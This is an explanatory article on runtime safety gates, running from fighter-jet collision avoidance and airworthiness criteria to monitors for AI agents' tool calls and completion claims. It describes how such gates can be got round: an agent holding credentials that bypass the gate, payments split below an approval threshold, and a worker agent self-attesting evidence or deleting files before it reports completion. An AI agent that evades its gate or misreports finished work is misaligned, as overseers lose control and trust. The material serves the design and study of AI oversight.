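In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet went into a dive and fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, was radioing him for the third time to recover when the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up. It recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground, according to Hobbs and colleagues. By June 2023, the system had saved 13 lives and 12 aircraft (Castrejon, 2023, *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance*).

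Auto GCAS is a switching gate with one fallback, the roll and pull-up. It keeps predicting where that manoeuvre would take the aircraft and starts it when waiting longer would bring the aircraft too close to the terrain. The pilot is the generator, and the gate doesn't need to detect whether the pilot is conscious, because it intervenes whenever the pilot fails to pull up in time, whatever the reason.

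The hard part is not interfering with pilots who are in control. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) defines a nuisance as an unnecessary, untimely or interruptive intervention. To avoid nuisances, the recovery must use the strongest command allowed, and the lowest point of its path must just reach the edge of a keep-out zone above the ground. A gentler or earlier pull-up would interrupt a pilot who could still have recovered alone. But this leaves no margin beyond the keep-out zone, so the zone has to cover every error in the aircraft's estimated height and in the terrain data. In the Arizona dive, the jet was losing more than 900 feet a second on average, so even a half-second delay would have mattered. Castrejon also describes a test pilot flying an F-35 at low level through West Virginia in 2019 to confirm that the software gave no false warnings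 there.

Two of Auto GCAS's requirements break the theorem's assumptions by design. The system does not activate if a subsystem it relies on has failed, so a failed gate lets every command through. The pilot can also interrupt it or turn it off, so the generator can bypass the gate. Both choices are reasonable when the generator is a trained pilot, because an F-16 without the gate is no more dangerous than it was before 2014, and an unconscious pilot can't turn the gate off. With an untrusted neural network in control, either choice would remove the guarantee.

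Test aircraft that carry AI controllers therefore use a human pilot as the fallback. The X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, has a monitor that confines the AI to a smaller range of speeds and manoeuvres than the aircraft can handle. If the AI leaves that range, the pilot takes over. A pilot is hard to certify but can deal with situations that nobody programmed for.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a less abrupt gate on the same aircraft. The gate simulates a backup manoeuvre and gradually replaces the pilot's command with the backup's as the smallest safety margin along the simulated path shrinks, so the pilot keeps partial control near the limit. In fourteen test scenarios over five flights, it enforced limits on g-force, altitude and position, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them.

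Humans flew all fourteen scenarios, although Singletary and colleagues also intend the gate for AI pilots. Even if the scenarios had been random samples of what the gate would face, fourteen successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 19%, at 95% confidence. The case for the gate therefore rests mainly on its proof and the accuracy of the aircraft model. The flights show that the design works on a real jet.

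### Airworthiness criteria for a neural network

The US military uses the criteria in a handbook, MIL-HDBK-516C, to judge whether an aircraft is fit to fly. These criteria rely on engineers being able to check the control function directly, which is impractical for a large neural network, especially one that keeps learning in flight. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) examines whether a gate that alters unsafe commands could make up for the missing check.

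A verified gate lets engineers prove less about the controller, but the handbook provides no way to present this reasoning. Rowanhill and colleagues therefore wrote it out as an *assurance argument*, a tree that breaks a safety claim into smaller claims until evidence supports each one.

They went through two sections of the handbook, 14 and 15, and found two criteria that a neural network could not practically meet by the usual methods:

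- Criterion 15.2.3 requires a plan for verifying all the system's functions. They concluded that the argument could meet this one, because the main function to verify is keeping the aircraft within stated safety constraints, which is the gate's job.
- Criterion 14.3.3 requires an evaluation of whether the software contributes to hazards. The argument meets it only in part, since it covers only the hazards that the gate's constraints prevent. A gate that enforces a minimum altitude does nothing about a network that wastes fuel.

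The first claim in the argument is that every command from the network passes through the gate, which is the no-bypass rule. The second is that the gate outputs only commands that satisfy the constraints. This requires the gate's barrier functions to be correct and possible to satisfy at the same time. If they hold now, some available command must keep them holding at the next step, and the gate must find it in time. Together these claims establish most of what a design-time certificate would.

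Supporting these assumptions takes 51 pieces of evidence by the paper's count, although its breakdown by type adds up to 55. The largest group is made up of eleven proofs and other mathematical analyses. Others include eight analyses of requirements, eight analyses of simulation inputs, six expert reviews and five sets of simulation results. For the barrier functions alone, engineers need an official sign-off on the safety constraint, checks of the vehicle model against more detailed simulations, and a table of limits on disturbances. They must also document delays and test corner cases.

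The printed list for barrier functions does not separately list errors in the estimated state. That may be tolerable for an aircraft with good instruments, but it would leave out the main source of risk for one that estimates its position from camera images, such as the aircraft GUARDIAN kept on the runway.

The result is a plan for an abstract design, so an applicant would still have to collect the evidence for a particular aircraft. Rowanhill and colleagues also did not have time to analyse several important sections, including 4 and 6, which concern systems and control behaviour. They have shown how a gate could help with two difficult criteria, but not that a gated neural network could pass the whole handbook.

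### NASA's recommendations for civil aircraft

*Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), written at NASA, makes preliminary recommendations for civil aviation to inform regulators and industry standards. It compares them with ASTM F3269-21, a November 2021 industry standard for using gates around complex aircraft functions.

Several recommendations concern independence. A condition that makes the untrusted controller fail must not also disable the monitor or the fallback, and engineers must identify any remaining dependencies among these components. For example, if a neural network and its gate both take the aircraft's position from one satellite receiver, a single fault could cause a dangerous command and also make the gate admit it. Separate software would not help, because both would still use the same faulty position.

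The monitor must also confirm that its inputs are valid. Brat and Pai point to satellite navigation, where receivers already compare redundant measurements to find a faulty signal. As with the braking car's distance sensor, this works only if the measurements don't share the fault.

The recommendations for the fallback are close to the design-time certificate. Engineers must verify that the fallback is safe from any viable state once the monitor detects a violation, that it covers all foreseeable operating conditions, and that the conditions they assumed match those in actual use. A car certified for a dry warehouse would fail the last check if driven outdoors. The ASTM standard also requires that exactly one source supply the output at any time, which is half of the no-bypass rule.

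Timing matters because a monitor checks the system only at intervals. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, used a computer proof assistant to verify the switching design while treating the untrusted controller as a black box. Their rule requires three proofs:

1. The system starts in a safe state, and either the monitor's condition or a separate handover condition holds.
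2. While the untrusted controller runs, the system stays safe, and whenever the monitor's condition fails, the handover condition holds.
3. From any state that meets the handover condition, the fallback keeps the system safe.

In one example, two drones fly towards each other along the same line, each at up to v m/s. The fallback moves one drone sideways with acceleration a until the drones are D metres apart in that direction, which takes √(2D/a) seconds. If the monitor checks at least every T seconds, the untrusted controller may continue only while the gap exceeds

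D + 2v · (T + √(2D/a))

With D at 10 m, v at 10 m/s and a at 5 m/s², checking every tenth of a second requires a gap of 52 m, and checking every half second requires 60 m. A slower monitor can be just as safe, but it has to interrupt the controller earlier. The proof assumes that each check uses the drones' true positions, so sensor errors would require a further margin.

Brat and Pai suggest that a higher rate of false alarms may be tolerable where more is at stake. The Auto GCAS designers instead put avoiding false alarms ahead of preventing collisions, so that pilots would not switch the system off. An AI controller should not be able to switch off its gate, but an operator may remove the gate if it stops the machine from doing its job.

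The recommendations and the standard differ on how much checking the untrusted controller still needs. The ASTM standard supports putting gates around functions that have not gone through the usual development checks. Brat and Pai still require full checking of these functions, as a second layer of defence against unexpected interactions. The theorem supports the standard's position as long as its assumptions hold, since the bound is the same for every generator. But a badly written generator can break those assumptions, for example by using so much of a shared computer's time that the gate responds late. Checking the generator protects against such failures, so it remains worthwhile even with a gate.

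### When the action is a tool call

An AI agent acts by calling tools, which are programs that might send a payment, delete a file or run a command. The terms from the braking car example also apply here, though they describe quite different things.

| | Braking car | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| State | Distance, speed and road surface | Balances, past payments and who controls the receiving account |
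| What is hidden | Whether the road is wet | Whether the recipient is a fraudster |
| Actuator | Accelerator and brakes | The bank connection that executes payments |
| Fallback | Full braking | Hold the payment and ask a person |
| Viable action | Leaves room to stop | Keeps losses within a limit even if the gate holds every later payment |

A gate for software is easier to build in one respect, because a payment can usually wait while the gate checks it, whereas an aircraft keeps moving. Refusing the payment also leaves the money where it was. But stopping the agent doesn't undo a payment or an email it has already sent, and can even do harm if the agent is halfway through a job, such as replacing a database whose old copy it has already deleted. The gate therefore has to check before each irreversible step whether stopping afterwards would still be acceptable.

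Software agents have no laws of motion from which to calculate which actions are safe, but a simple rule can be enough for a narrow requirement. Suppose a bank wants to lose less than $5,000 to any one fraudulent recipient. The gate can require a second person's approval for any payment that would bring the recipient's unapproved total to $5,000 or more. The limit holds whether or not the recipient is honest, so the gate doesn't need to detect fraud. Honest recipients of larger sums have to wait for approval, and a fraudster with ten accounts could still collect nearly $50,000 because the limit applies to each recipient separately.

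The no-bypass rule depends mostly on who holds the credentials. If the agent has the bank password, or can run any program on a computer that stores it, the agent can pay without going through the gate. The password has to be stored where only the gate can use it.

### Comparing capacity with unobserved risk

Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose a general rule for such agents. The gate allows an action only if

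observed capacity ≥ estimated bound on unobserved risk + safety margin

Capacity measures how well the action fits the agent's normal behaviour. The estimate of unobserved risk has three parts:

- *drift*, or how far the agent's recent mix of tool calls and transaction outcomes has moved from a reference mix
- *structural bias*, or whether the system blocks one group of customers much more often than the rest
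- the *reality gap*, or whether actions that look harmless one by one form a harmful sequence.

The paper presents the rule as a design principle, not a theorem. Its software, RiskGate, runs a series of separate checks instead of calculating the difference between capacity and risk. Any check can block an action, and none can lift a block. This is sensible because a faulty extra check can make the gate less useful but can't make it admit more actions.

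"Bound" is too strong a word for the estimate, which, unlike a confidence tube, has no stated probability of being right. Marín and Chaudhary describe the design as conservative, but the part that learns the drift thresholds loses two points for a needless block and only one for a missed anomaly, which favours thresholds that let more anomalies through.

The main example is a fraud in which an attacker has the agent attempt five payments of $4,800 to the same account within half an hour, each just below the $5,000 at which a second person must approve. The drift measure reaches only 0.002 bits, against a threshold of 0.085. A separate check for suspicious sequences blocks the fifth payment, but the first four, worth $19,200, have already gone. The check is meant to catch at least three payments that are each below the limit but reach it together, so it could have acted on the third. Even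 then, $9,600 would have been lost, whereas the simple rule about totals would have held the second payment.

The framework borrows the viability kernel from the mathematics control engineers use, but it defines the safe region by the gate's own statistics for drift, bias and stability, which don't include the account balance. In this example, the overall viability index, which runs from −1 to 1, therefore stayed near its starting value of 0.91 while money was paid out of the accounts. A control engineer would want a map from the state of the accounts to the payments acceptable in that state, but the framework doesn't provide one.

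The fallback is an emergency stop followed by human review. Marín and Chaudhary prove that the system can always remain viable, but the proof counts every state after a stop as viable. They call the theorem deliberately weak. It shows that the gate can always stop the agent, but not that stopping prevents the harm.

The framework also forecasts how long the agent has before its index reaches zero. In a second worked example, a lending agent gradually refuses more applicants from a minority group. The framework forecasts another 1,219 decisions, although without intervention the system would break its fairness limit after about 181. The index is an average, so healthy drift and stability scores hide the problem. Marín and Chaudhary call such forecasts conservative because the index reaches zero after the first individual limit fails, but overestimating the time left is dangerous. In the example,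 a separate check on refusal rates catches the problem first.

The gate does better on independence because it relies on records of tool calls and outcomes rather than the agent's account of itself. But its drift measure groups calls by tool and customer tier, so it doesn't detect when an agent keeps using the same tool but changes the recipients or amounts. The reference mix also comes from past behaviour, so replacing the agent's model could make the gate's calibration obsolete.

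RiskGate does not by itself ensure a single path to action, because it is a software library that can block only the tools someone has connected to it. Marín and Chaudhary suggest running it as a layer on top of an agent platform but leave that to future work. Based on analysis, they rated the design's coverage of eleven documented AI agent failures as high for two, partial for eight and low for one. They report no measured detection or false-alarm rates, so alpha and beta are both unknown.

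### A gate on the claim that work is finished

*Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes a gate for a narrower action, reporting a task as complete. Several AI agents divide the task, and a worker must submit a claim that it has finished, with supporting evidence. A separate verifier then decides whether the system may make the report.

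The verifier admits a claim only if eleven conditions hold. Among other things, the claim must match the current objective, the evidence must meet a minimum standard, someone must be accountable for the task, and every question that blocks the claim must be resolved. If any condition is uncertain, the verifier withholds the claim. Auto GCAS does the opposite and stops intervening when one of its supporting systems fails. The verifier also can't change the work it examines. If it could quietly repair a faulty result and then approve it, the record would no longer separate checking from repairing.

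Of 1,800 verifications with a known outcome, 1,791 (99.5%) succeeded. Almost all 1,800 were tests or other artificial events, and most came from a single burst of activity. Only 17 came from real work, and the verifier admitted nine of those claims and blocked eight. The records give only a generic reason for the blocks. They can't be used to determine how many of the eight blocks were needless or how many of the nine admitted claims were wrong. Nguyen and Tran present the figures as an account of what the gate did, not as evidence that it makes the system safer, and they did not compare the system with one that has no gate.

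Nguyen and Tran also tried a second, automatic checker that only gave advice. It agreed with the final outcome in 98.6% of comparable cases, but it flagged 518 of 2,044 cases as risky, and only two of those flags were correct. They kept it as an adviser because it would have stopped a lot of good work if it had the authority to block.

The eleven conditions are a reasonable checklist for finished work, but they are not a viability map. They establish that evidence exists and that someone has taken responsibility, but not that the result is correct or harmless. Verification is also only partly independent, because the worker can supply the evidence for its own claim, though it can't approve the claim. This leaves room for the self-attestation that Bhardwaj and colleagues warn about, unless the verifier can check the evidence with tests that the worker can't influence.

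The larger gap is that the gate controls what the system reports but not what the agents do. Every completion claim is supposed to pass through the verifier, and all four real tasks recorded as complete did, but the agents' tool calls don't. A worker may already have deleted files or sent messages by the time it claims to have finished. Withholding the claim is a safe fallback for a false report but not for a harmful action. The design includes a way to roll back bad work under human supervision, but the records contain no real rollback, so its reliability is unknown.

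Software teams already close this gap with a method that Nguyen and Tran cite as a model for their gate. Programmers change a copy of the code, and the change reaches users only after it passes tests. Agents could work the same way, with tools that affect only a copy. Releasing the result would then be the irreversible action, and only the gate could do it. This suits code and documents well, but it doesn't help with payments or messages, which have no effect until they leave the copy and can't be taken back once they do.
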